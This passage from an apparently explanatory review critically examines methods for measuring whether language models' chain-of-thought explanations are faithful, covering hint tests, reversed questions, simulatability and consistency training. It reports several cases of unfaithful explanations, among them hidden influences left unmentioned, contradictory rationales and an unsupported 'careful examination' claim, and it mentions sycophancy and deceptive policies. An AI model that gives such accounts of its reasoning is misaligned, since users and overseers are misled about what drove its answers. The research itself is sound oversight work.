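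As this example shows, the normalised score can be well above 1, so it can't be read as a percentage of unfaithful answers. It also depends on accuracy, because its divisor, N, falls towards 0.25 as a model gets better at a four-option task. This raises the score even if U stays the same.

Across all the models and tasks, accuracy explained 2.5% of the variance in the original measure and 74% in the normalised one. The divisor accounts for some of this, but the version with different orders has no divisor, and accuracy explained even more of its variance (86.2%). Such a link is hard to avoid because two sets of mostly correct answers have to match on most questions, as in Lanham and colleagues' own results. Bentham and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't use the match rate to assess faithfulness, since it would imply that a model reasons unfaithfully whenever it does a task well.

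Among capable models, scores still rose with size after normalisation. Llama 2's scores rose both with and without it, although not on every task. Without normalisation, the 70-billion-parameter model had the highest match rate of the three sizes on five of the eight tasks. It had the lowest on AQuA and MMLU, where reasoning improved its accuracy by more than nine points. A larger model's answers can therefore change more often if reasoning helps it more.

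The FLAN-T5 results are less useful because the published ARC-Easy figures are identical for the models with 77 million, 2.85 billion and 11.3 billion parameters, which is probably an error.

### When the model has to write out its steps

In probing experiments, larger models also settle on an answer earlier. Boppana and colleagues tested several sizes of DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux and found that their probes predicted the final answer more accurately at the start of the reasoning in larger models, though results for the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions were very similar. In smaller models, the text revealed the answer almost as early as the hidden states did. The researchers take this to mean that smaller models' reasoning is more faithful, and they attribute the difference to larger models' greater knowledge.

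If that explanation is right, the trend should disappear on problems that even a large model can't solve without writing out the steps. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, used such a problem. Four boxes contain the letters A to D, and the model has to track them through 2 to 24 swaps, writing out the contents of every box after each swap. Xin then replaced one of the written steps with a wrong arrangement and let the model continue. If the model uses what it has written, its final answer should be the result of applying the remaining swaps to the wrong arrangement.

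These are the results for the Qwen3 models that had received further training after pretraining. Guessing would be right 4.2% of the time.

| Parameters | Right without steps, 2 swaps | Right without steps, 4 or more swaps | Right with steps, 24 swaps | Answer followed the altered step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8.7% | 4.3% | 2.7% | 17.8% |
| 1.7B | 23.3% | 5.0% | 44.7% | 85.4% |
| 4B | 46.3% | 4.8% | 85.0% | 91.3% |
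| 8B | 44.7% | 5.1% | 69.3% | 94.1% |
| 14B | 58.3% | 3.9% | 99.7% | 99.6% |

The largest model was almost always right when it wrote out its steps, so its answers with and without reasoning matched about as often as its direct answers were right. The match rate would therefore be about 58% on problems with two swaps and 4% on those with four or more. The model would look far less faithful on the shorter problems by Lanham and colleagues' measure, even though it wrote out its steps in the same way on the longer ones.

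The last column rises with size, as it also did in Gemma 3 (from 27% to 98%) and Llama 3 (from 7% to 73%). Xin concludes that larger models rely on their written steps more. The result for large models is convincing, because the altered step determined nearly all of their answers. The low rates for small models are harder to interpret, because a model can only follow an altered step if it carries out all the remaining swaps correctly. The smallest Qwen3 model could rarely do that even when no step had been altered.

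Small models rarely ignored the altered step. Ignoring it would have returned them to the correct sequence, which no model did in more than 6% of cases. Most failures were new mistakes. Across all models, the rate of following the altered step correlated at 0.99 with the share of problems on which the model's own steps were right up to that point.

Xin tried to remove the effect of ability by counting only problems on which the model had made no mistakes before the altered step. Among the 12 models that could do the task reasonably well, the rate still rose with size (a rank correlation of 0.80). But this control doesn't account for mistakes made after the altered step, and smaller models probably make more of those. The experiment shows that large models depend on their written steps when they can't do the task without them, but it doesn't establish that small models depend on theirs any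 less.

### Do larger models mention what changed their answers?

A model's explanation can be accurate even if the model didn't need it, so some researchers test the explanation's content instead. In *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) inserted a random adjective or adverb into each question, then checked whether the model's answer changed and whether its explanation mentioned the inserted word. If, for example, adding "frozen" before "lake" changes a model's answer about whether a man is swimming, a faithful explanation should mention that the lake is frozen.

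The original *counterfactual test* measures the share of answer-changing words that appear in the explanation. A model could score 100% by repeating the whole question in every explanation, which would reveal nothing about which words mattered. The *correlational counterfactual test* prevents this by also counting mentions of words that made little difference:

CCT = corr(M, I)

M is 1 if the explanation mentions the inserted word and 0 if it doesn't. I is the word's effect on the model's answer, measured by how far the probabilities of the possible answers moved. Siegel and colleagues also introduced a simpler version, the phi-CCT, in which I is 1 if the answer changed and 0 if it didn't. The phi-CCT doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, and it explained 92% of the variance in the full test, compared with 6% for the original counterfactual test.

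When both quantities are either 0 or 1, the correlation can be written as:

(T − F) × √[ p(1 − p) / (m(1 − m)) ]

T is the share of answer-changing words that the explanations mention, F is the share of other words that they mention, p is the share of all inserted words that change the answer, and m is the share that the explanations mention. Suppose 100 of 1,000 inserted words change the answer, and the explanations mention 60 of those and 180 of the other 900. Then T is 0.6, F is 0.2, p is 0.1 and m is 0.24, which gives a score of about 0.28. If the explanations repeat every question in full, T and F are both 1, so their difference is zero. (Strictly, the correlation is then undefined, because M never varies.) Mentioning words at random would also give a score of about zero.

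Siegel and colleagues tested 31 pretrained models and their 31 instruction-tuned versions, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The eight families were Gemma 2, Mistral, OLMo 2, Qwen 1.5, Qwen 2, Qwen 2.5, Yi 1 and Yi 1.5. For each of three commonsense datasets, they used 20,000 insertions, chosen from the 5% that another model rated most natural.

Larger models did better within each family. In Qwen 2.5, which had seven sizes, the larger models mentioned more of the words that changed their answers and fewer of those that didn't.

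Longer explanations raise both of these rates. A model told to be comprehensive mentions more of the words that matter and more of those that don't, so comparing models at a single length can favour one just for its style. Siegel and colleagues therefore gave the instruction-tuned models five different instructions about length and compared the whole range of trade-offs each model could achieve. Larger models achieved better trade-offs. Instruction tuning mostly moved models to a different point within the same range, and whether this raised or lowered their scores depended on the dataset.

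This is better evidence that faithfulness increases with size than a rise in scores on the plain counterfactual test would be. But Siegel and colleagues point out that a commonsense question may have only one natural solution. A competent model trained to sound like a person would then mention the right words without reporting anything about its own process. The test also checks only for the exact word, so it misses synonyms and counts a mention even when the explanation calls the word irrelevant.

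### Do larger models' explanations help an observer?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used simulatability, which doesn't depend on whether an explanation contains a particular word. An observer sees a model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to a similar one, first without the model's explanation and then with it. Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) is the share of the gap between the first prediction's accuracy and perfect accuracy that the explanation closes:

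NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For Qwen 3 32B, observers were right 71.2% of the time without explanations and 81.4% with them. The explanations added 10.3 of the 28.8 points needed to reach 100%, so the score is 35.6%. A score of 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means they made the predictions worse.

The study used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, employees leaving their jobs and moral dilemmas. In most cases, both questions described real records that differed in one or two details, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. Five language models acted as observers, and the researchers averaged their results for each of the 18 models they tested:

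| Family | Models, smallest to largest | NSG |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B | 11.0%, 15.8%, 24.2%, 29.2%, 33.9%, 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 | 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 17.5%, 36.5%, 33.7%, 34.9% |
| GPT-5 | nano, mini, GPT-5.2 | 32.8%, 34.3%, 34.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | Haiku, Sonnet, Opus | 26.8%, 33.8%, 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 | Flash, Pro | 30.8%, 28.4% |

Explanations from the smallest models helped least. Qwen 3's scores improved with each increase in size. Gemma 3's stopped improving at 4 billion parameters, where it had the highest score of any model. The three proprietary families showed no consistent trend.

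Part of the gain came from fewer false predictions of change. When a model's answer stayed the same on the second question, observers wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without the explanation and in 12% to 20% with it. Almost any sensible explanation might have this effect, so Mayne and colleagues tested replacements written by models from other families that had given the same answer. These were nearly as useful. In Qwen 3, for example, NSG was 34.2% with the model's own explanations and 31.2% with the replacements. Across the five families, a model's own explanations scored only 1.7 to 4.3 points higher, so only a small part of each score seems to depend on information a model has about itself.

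Some models also answer more randomly than others, which affects the comparison. If a model would answer the same question differently on another run, no observer can predict it perfectly. Mayne and colleagues estimated the highest possible NSG as 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The two models have almost the same NSG, but Qwen's is 46% of its maximum and Gemma's is 38%. The researchers didn't estimate a maximum for the smallest models. If those models answer more randomly, that partly explains their low scores.

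The study also counted highly misleading explanations, those after which all five observers predicted the wrong answer. The rate fell from 15.1% in the smallest Qwen model to 7.4% in the largest, and from 12.9% to 6.2% in Gemma 3. It ranged from 5.8% to 8.8% in the proprietary models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight ahead, killing four men, and swerving, killing four women. It continued and explained that it follows a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal, but it swerved when the men and women changed places.

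NSG varied widely by subject. It was 42.8% on diabetes and 6.0% on moral dilemmas, where all four Gemma 3 models had negative scores. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on moral dilemmas, compared with 33.7% overall.

### Which size trends survive a change of metric?

Scores improve from very small to medium-sized models in both tests of explanations. The tests use different kinds of edits and different ways of scoring, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that very small models give less informative explanations. For larger models, Siegel and colleagues found gains up to 72 billion parameters, whereas NSG levels off in Gemma 3 and has no clear trend in the proprietary families. The proprietary models' sizes are also secret, so their order is inferred from the companies' product ranges.

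Larger models depend less on their reasoning on familiar multiple-choice questions, where they keep their direct answers more often, but more on the box problems, where they follow altered steps more often. Both results are to be expected if larger models are better at the tasks, so neither is good evidence that faithfulness itself rises or falls with size.

These comparisons don't include the frontier models released in the second half of 2026. Xin's study appeared in October 2026, but the largest model in it has 14 billion parameters, and the newest models in the NSG study are from late 2025.

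### Differences between families and between judges

Models of similar size can score very differently. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) compares MiniMax with Qwen3.5-122B, which each use about 10 billion parameters per token. On a measure of how necessary the written steps were to the answer, MiniMax scored 37% and Qwen 0%. The study attributes such differences to whether developers used reinforcement learning to train a model to reason.

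Other evidence on training is mixed. On the box problems, Xin found that Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters followed altered steps about equally often before and after post-training, with differences of less than three percentage points. *RFEval*, which inserted flawed arguments, found lower faithfulness after reinforcement learning. The two studies measured different kinds of dependence, so the same training could raise one score and lower the other.

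The widest comparison of families measures disclosure rather than prediction consistency. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine families. It gave them misleading hints of the kind described earlier and checked whether the reasoning acknowledged each hint that changed a model's answer. A model can do badly on this test even if its reasoning always supports its answer.

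Claude Sonnet 4, acting as the judge, found an acknowledgement in 39.7% of cases for Seed-1.6-Flash and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model uses per token explained only 7% of the variance in this rate between models. GPT-OSS-120B, which uses 5.1 billion parameters per token, had the second-highest rate, at 84.9%.

Young also scored the same reasoning with a two-stage method. It first searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested", and counted any match as an acknowledgement. Three language models then judged the cases without a match. The table shows how the two methods scored eight of the models:

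| Model | Parameters used per token | Claude Sonnet 4 | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 37B | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.1B | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 32B | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37B | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 7B | 56.9% | 80.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | undisclosed | 39.7% | 37.1% |

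Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the 12 models by one method and first by the other. Even the effect of size within a family can reverse between methods. The larger OLMo model scores 24 points higher than the smaller one with Claude Sonnet 4, but 8 points lower with the two-stage method.

The methods give different results mainly because they count different things, as *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) explains. The phrase search detects whether the reasoning mentions the hint, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning presented the hint as a reason for the answer. A model that writes "the professor suggested B, but I'll work it out myself" and then chooses B would pass the first test and could fail the second. Of the 2,034 cases where the hint was an expert's opinion, 883 had an acknowledgement that only the two-stage method found, and 2 had one that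 only Claude Sonnet 4 found.

The companion study reports a rank correlation of 0.67 between the two methods' model rankings. With only 12 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.16 to 0.90, so the rankings could agree closely or hardly at all, although *Lie to Me* describes them as stable across the two methods.

Hint tests may also become less useful as models improve. In a summary of their NSG study, Mayne, Kang and colleagues argue that frontier models now rarely follow misleading hints, which leaves few cases to score. The open-weight models Young tested in early 2026 still changed to the hinted answer in 20% to 45% of runs on average. But their scores are hard to compare, because each covers only the questions on which a hint changed that model's answer. MiniMax-M2.5's score is based on 554 cases and Qwen3.5-27B's on 1,308, and the two sets may differ in how difficult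 the questions are or how persuasive the hints are.

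## Can a consistent model still be unfaithful?

Comparing scores between models is useful only if the tests measure faithfulness. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that existing tests instead measure self-consistency, meaning how well a model's outputs fit together, and that a model can be self-consistent without being faithful.

Suppose a model decides which of two cities is larger by how famous they are, but explains its answer with population figures. It gives the same answer on every run, reverses its answer when someone swaps the cities in the question, and always gives explanations that support its answers. The model would pass a consistency test of any of these behaviors, even though its explanations never mention fame, the actual basis for its answers.

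### Tests that look only at outputs

Most faithfulness tests compare a model's outputs before and after an edit. Parcalabescu and Frank object that faithfulness concerns the process behind the answer, which these tests don't examine. One set of parameters might produce the answer while another produces the explanation. If both sets were trained on human text, the answer and explanation could match even though neither set relied on the other.

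Consistency tests have been compared to a police interview. A contradiction can expose a false story, but suspects who have been consistent for hours may still contradict themselves later. Similarly, a model that has passed every edit so far may fail on an untried one.

A model that samples its words at random may recall different facts on different runs and reason faithfully from each. Its answers would then contradict each other even though every explanation was accurate, so Parcalabescu and Frank's claim that self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness needs a qualification.

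### Comparing the words behind the answer and the explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank designed CC-SHAP to get closer to a model's workings. It compares how much each input word contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. To find a word's contribution, the method hides random subsets of the input and measures the average change in the output's probability when the word is present, which is the word's Shapley value. It then divides each contribution by the total size of all the contributions. For an explanation, it does this for every token in the explanation and takes the mean.

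If a_j is word j's share of the influence on the answer and e_j its share of the influence on the explanation, the score is the cosine similarity between the two sets of shares:

CC-SHAP = Σ a_j e_j / (√(Σ a_j²) × √(Σ e_j²))

A score of 1 means that the words matter in the same proportions to both outputs. A negative score means that words which make one output more likely tend to make the other less likely.

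In the loan example, suppose the shares for debt, income and postcode are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 for the decision, and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for the explanation. The score is 0.17 / (0.81 × 0.65), or about 0.32. It is low because the postcode has a large influence on the decision but little influence on the explanation.

The objection also applies to CC-SHAP, as Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge. CC-SHAP measures which words matter, but not how the model uses them. A model could refuse applicants whose debt and income are both round numbers, then explain that the debt exceeds 40% of income. Both the decision and the explanation would depend on the same two figures, so the score would be high. CC-SHAP is also a test of behaviour itself, since it hides words and records output probabilities. A low score doesn't prove unfaithfulness either, because an explanation has to be grammatical, and some of its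 tokens will depend on words that didn't affect the decision.

### Running the tests on the same models

Earlier studies had used different models and datasets, so Parcalabescu and Frank ran their tests on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 questions per task. The table shows the share of cases that each test counted as faithful on e-SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs:

| Test | Result that counts as faithful | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B chat | GPT-2 |
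|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edits | No inserted word changes the answer without a mention | 65% | 52% | 58% |
| Biasing features | No suggested answer changes the answer without a mention | 1% | 38% | 100% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewording the reasoning leaves the answer the same | 47% | 71% | 100% |
| Early answering | Cutting the reasoning short changes the answer | 53% | 27% | 0% |
| Filler tokens | Replacing the reasoning with dots changes the answer | 57% | 27% | 0% |
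| Adding mistakes | An error in the reasoning changes the answer | 58% | 18% | 0% |

The tests disagree most clearly on GPT-2, which gave the same answers whatever the researchers did to its reasoning. It therefore scored 100% on tests that count stability as faithful and 0% on tests that count change as faithful. The chat version of Llama 2 7B scored higher than the original on biasing features and paraphrasing but lower on the other four tests. Much of the disagreement comes from what each test counts as faithful, so an average across all six would be hard to interpret.

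CC-SHAP agreed most often with counterfactual edits, but the agreement was weak. On e-SNLI, the correlation between the two was no higher than 0.12 for any model. With 100 questions, a correlation below about 0.2 could plausibly be due to chance.

### Contradictory answers to reversed questions

Contradictions can still show that something is wrong. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". They wrote 4,834 pairs, on subjects such as film release dates and the locations of places, and removed those where the same answer to both questions could be right.

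The researchers sampled ten answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. A model that never contradicts itself gives ten yeses and ten noes to a pair of questions, even if it has the facts wrong. They counted a pair as unfaithful if at least 15 of the 20 answers were the same and the model also leaned towards that answer, by at least five percentage points, on similar questions.

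GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49%, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.42%. DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget had a rate of 0.04%, or two pairs. All of these models are more than a year old.

In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no in 198 of 200 runs, and in one of these it pointed out that India is in the northern hemisphere. That argument implies a yes to the reversed question, but the model answered no to that as well in 126 of 200 runs. In one of those runs, it argued that places on different continents can't meaningfully be south of each other. No single rule produces both answers, so at least one explanation leaves out something that affected the result.

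Another possibility is that the order of the names affects which facts the model recalls, and the model then reasons faithfully from them. This might explain about half of the unfaithful pairs in the typical model, which involved only inconsistent facts, such as two release dates for one film. It can't explain the 18% in which the facts stayed the same but the argument changed.

The lowest rates are also uncertain. When Arcuschin and colleagues took more samples from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of only 76% of the unfaithful pairs still qualified as unfaithful. They also estimate that about 2% of all pairs, or roughly 97, are still ambiguous, which is far more than the 18 or so on which DeepSeek-R1 gave contradictory answers.

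A model can also have a low contradiction rate because it declines to answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet contradicted itself slightly less often with a small thinking budget than with a much larger one. But with the small budget, it failed to give a clear yes or no at least once on 27.1% of the questions, compared with 6.5% with the large one. Avoiding contradictions this way is no evidence that its explanations were more faithful.

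Other failures involve no contradiction between answers. On a university mathematics problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking had to find every n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. It found a solution for n = 1, tried one example for n = 2, and claimed that "careful examination" ruled out everything above 1. The conclusion is correct and matches the reasoning, but the reasoning contains no such examination. When the researchers showed the step to the same model in a new chat, it judged the step invalid.

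### Are stable answers less faithful?

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) report in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* that when a model repeatedly reaches the same medical decision, this is not a sign that its explanations are more reliable. They gave six models 150 questions written for US medical licensing exams. To measure answer consistency, they had each model answer every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7.

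Each model named five clinical concepts behind its answer, then answered the question again with each concept removed in turn. The causal faithfulness score is the share of removals that changed the answer, which averaged 23.3%. Across the 900 combinations of model and question, answer consistency and causal faithfulness had a rank correlation of −0.466. The correlation was negative for every model, ranging from −0.32 to −0.65.

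Random variation could produce part of this, and it would make unstable answers look more faithful than stable ones. If a model's answers to a question split between two options in proportions p and 1 − p, two random draws differ with probability 2p(1 − p). For a 70/30 split, that is 42%, so 42% of the removals would appear to change the answer even if none of the cited concepts mattered. The figure would be 9.5% for a 95/5 split and zero for a perfectly stable answer.

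The size of this effect depends on how the researchers sampled the answers to the edited questions. They give the temperature for the ten repeated runs but not for the edited questions, and they describe no control in which the model answered the unedited question again. A temperature of zero would remove most of the random variation. Even then, an almost undecided model might change its answer after any small edit, such as the removal of an irrelevant word.

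Another of their experiments provides a rough baseline. They reworded each question three times without changing its clinical content and recorded how often the answer stayed the same:

| Model | Answer consistency over ten runs | Answer changed after removing a cited concept | Answer changed after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 96% | 23% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92% | 25% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 92% | 33% | 14% |
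| MiniMax | 91% | 13% | 14% |
| GLM-4.7 | 83% | 28% | 30% |
| OpenBioLLM | 73% | 28% | 51% |

For the last three models, harmless rewording changed the answer at least as often as removing a concept that the model had cited as important. This is a harsh comparison, because rewording alters more of the text than a single deletion does. Still, the faithfulness scores for these models may reflect little more than instability. For the other three models, removals changed the answer more often than rewording did, by 9 to 19 points, so some of the cited concepts probably did affect their answers.

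Noise doesn't explain all of the changed answers. On the questions that MedGemma answered least consistently, 90% of the removals changed its answer, while two random draws from five options differ at most 80% of the time on average. There are probably few such questions, however, since MedGemma was so consistent overall.

An answer may also stay the same because several good reasons support it. If five symptoms all point to one diagnosis, removing any one leaves four that still support it, so a model that used all five would score zero. Bolla and colleagues mention this limitation. The limitation also affects their finding that correct answers had lower causal faithfulness than wrong ones (0.212 compared with 0.398), because models tend to answer easy questions both correctly and consistently.

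They also warn that agreement between models can hide different reasoning. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but only 8.8% of the concepts cited by either model were cited by both. The overlap between runs of a single model was just as low, at 3% to 13%. The text of a model's reasoning was much more similar between runs, so the low overlap may reflect differences in wording.

### Do more samples make reasoning more faithful?

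*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) studied majority voting among sampled solutions. Four models attempted 100 GSM8K problems with 1, 5 or 20 samples per problem. The study counted a sample as faithful if its answer differed from the one the model gave when told to answer immediately.

This measure scores each sample separately, so taking more samples should make the average more precise without raising or lowering it. For GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, the average changed by about 0.10 or less. For Claude Opus 4.5, it was 0.270 with one sample, 0.891 with five and 0.661 with twenty.

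A fault in the measurement is more likely than Mehta's explanation, that Claude was overthinking and began to doubt correct answers, because a model that writes each solution separately can't react to the others. Suppose individual solutions were right 78% of the time throughout, as they were in the one-sample run. If 27% of them differed from the immediate answers, the immediate answers were right on at least 51% of the problems. If 89% differed, the immediate answers were right on at most 33%. But Mehta asked the same immediate question in both runs, at a temperature of zero, so the accuracy of the immediate answers should not have changed this much. Claude's reported accuracy with five and twenty samples, 74.3%, is also impossible on exactly 100 problems, so some results are probably missing.

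Extra samples raise the chance of finding at least one explanation with a particular feature. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* drew 128 samples per question from models that had seen a misleading hint. It then estimated the probability that at least one of k samples that followed the hint also acknowledged it. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this probability reached nearly 0.9 for a small Gemma model with 16 samples. It hardly rose for the small models when the hint was hidden in metadata or in a pattern of black squares.

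The study concludes that many explanations are incomplete rather than unfaithful. But a model that acknowledged the hint in only 13% of samples would also reach 89% with 16 samples, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 0.89. Someone who read only one of that model's explanations would have a 13% chance of seeing the hint acknowledged. If the model almost never acknowledged the hint, we would expect a nearly flat curve.

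### Do the metrics agree with human judgement?

In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) checked several metrics against FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of reasoning from four models that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. One metric removes each reasoning step in turn and averages how much the probability of the final answer changes. Faithful reasoning should score higher because the answer should depend on the steps.

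The metric tended to score genuine reasoning lower than explanations built around a fixed answer. Its AUC was 0.349, and 0.333 on correct answers, where guessing would give 0.5. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can recover when a step is missing, while an explanation built around a fixed answer may be more fragile. If so, the metric measures how much the answer depends on the text.

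Wrong answers made up 39% of the labelled passages but 69% of those labelled unfaithful. Calling every wrong answer unfaithful gave an AUC of 0.696, higher than any of the automatic metrics. On wrong answers alone, none of those metrics did detectably better than chance. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge that read the reasoning, did better than the metrics, with an AUC of 0.830 on correct answers and 0.679 on wrong ones.

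Human labels aren't a ground truth for faithfulness, though, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued. The annotators may have known which answers were wrong and been more suspicious of the reasoning behind them. The language-model judge may agree with the annotators partly because it is given the same text and detects the same flaws.

Angdembay and colleagues therefore built a second test without annotators. They gave models a hint towards the correct answer on problems they had just got wrong, and kept the cases in which the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. The step-removal metric again did worse than chance, with AUCs of 0.389 for a Llama model and 0.251 for a Qwen model. But the models solved 59% of the original questions when asked again without a hint. Many of the switches might therefore have happened without the hint, so these labels also need a repeated-sampling baseline.

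### Do the metrics agree with each other?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* applied several metrics to the same passages of reasoning. In these passages, the model had followed a hint without acknowledging it, which counts as unfaithful on a hint test. The test that replaces the reasoning with three dots classified more than 20% of them as faithful in many settings, and 72% in one.

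The study also used a method that makes a model unlearn one reasoning step at a time. The reasoning counts as faithful if unlearning any step changes the model's direct answer. By this measure, at least half of the testable passages from a small Llama model were faithful. The Gemma model showed the reverse pattern, with more faithful passages on the dots test and fewer on the unlearning test.

Some of this disagreement arises because the tests define faithfulness differently, so a passage can pass any one of them and fail the others. A hint test checks whether the text discloses an influence, the dots test checks whether the model needs the text, and the unlearning test checks whether the model's parameters contain information from the text that affects its answer. The unlearning test applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without its reasoning, and the dots test would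 usually count those cases as unfaithful.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, try to separate two of these properties, faithfulness and efficiency. A language model first identifies which earlier steps logically support each later step and the answer. The researchers then measure how much the tested model's predictions depend on those supporting steps (D₂) and how much on other earlier steps (D₁). Unfaithfulness is the share of dependence that the logic doesn't account for:

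D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

If D₁ is 1 and D₂ is 4, the score is 20%. Inefficiency is the share of all dependence that occurs in steps that don't lead to the answer. A model can be faithful but inefficient if it follows a detour that its reasoning describes.

In a controlled test, researchers secretly told a model that an expert had endorsed its original answer. Unfaithfulness at the answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on one mathematics dataset and from 2.9% to 6.2% on another, while unfaithfulness over the whole reasoning hardly changed. The measure therefore located the influence in about the right place. But it measures only dependence on earlier steps. If a model took its answer directly from the question and ignored its own reasoning, as in typical rationalisation, D₁ and D₂ would both be close to zero and their ratio would mean little.

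Liu and colleagues found that more uncertain answers were less faithful, with rank correlations of 0.330 to 0.796. In Bolla and colleagues' medical study, less stable answers looked more faithful. Both results would follow if uncertain answers were more sensitive to any change in the text, because Bolla and colleagues count a response to a missing concept as faithful, while Liu and colleagues count a response to a logically unnecessary step as unfaithful. Neither correlation is good evidence about faithfulness until the researchers correct for that general sensitivity.

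The two measures also differ from the human labels on how faithfulness relates to correctness. Liu and colleagues found no consistent link between unfaithfulness and wrong answers, Bolla and colleagues found wrong answers more faithful, and FaithCoT-Bench's annotators found them less faithful.

### Training models to be consistent

Pres and colleagues argue that developers should train models for self-consistency directly. Ordinary training scores one answer at a time, so it can miss problems that appear only when two answers are side by side, such as a model that changes its view to please each user. They propose adding a consistency term to the usual objective:

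L(θ) + λ × E[φ]

Here θ is the model's parameters, L is the ordinary objective, φ is 0 for a consistent set of answers and −1 for an inconsistent one, and λ sets the weight given to consistency. To train for faithful reasoning, developers would change a factor described as decisive in the model's output and check whether the answer changed accordingly, as with the lower repayments in the loan example. They wouldn't need a record of the model's true reasons, and checking whether two answers are consistent is often easier than writing a good one.

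They recognise that a model could score well by being so cautious that it never contradicts itself, much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did by withholding answers, so they recommend continuing to reward helpful and specific answers. They also accept that consistency doesn't guarantee honesty, since a model could learn a coherent but misleading policy. But they argue that deception becomes harder to sustain with more, and more varied, checks, and that a model trained to describe itself accurately might report its own deceptive intentions.

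The variety of test questions matters more than their number. The model that ranks cities by fame would pass any number of reversed questions, because fame gives compatible answers in both directions. To detect this, researchers need a question in which the more famous city has the smaller population.

Training a model on a measure of faithfulness makes the measure poor evidence if there is an easier way to score well than becoming faithful. A model can easily learn to give explanations that support its answers, because it can fit each explanation to an answer it has already chosen. Lee and colleagues raised this kind of consistency to 99% with no sign that the model relied more on the evidence it cited, and the gains from Zhao and Daumé's preference training on PEX may not reflect greater faithfulness either. Predicting how an unfamiliar edit will change the answer is harder to fake. A model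 can get better at this by describing its behaviour more accurately or by changing its behaviour to fit the description, and either would make its explanations more useful.

Consistency training has had mixed results so far. Arcuschin and colleagues, who propose training on reversed questions, cite work in which consistency training against one kind of bias carried over to eight others. Pres and colleagues cite an experiment in which it made models more sycophantic. Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model towards the relationships that their measure scores highly. On one mathematics dataset, unfaithfulness rose from 17.3% to 19.8% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 18.3% with their combined method.

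Consistency tests can still provide some evidence of faithfulness if researchers leave them out of training and they differ enough from the training data. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* criticizes a method that trains models to admit outside influences because its held-out tests closely resembled the training examples. For the city model, developers could train it on reversed questions and then test it with invented populations, such as 50,000 for Paris and two million for Leicester. If it still chose Paris as the larger city, its consistent answers to the reversed questions would not have come from the population figures in its explanations.
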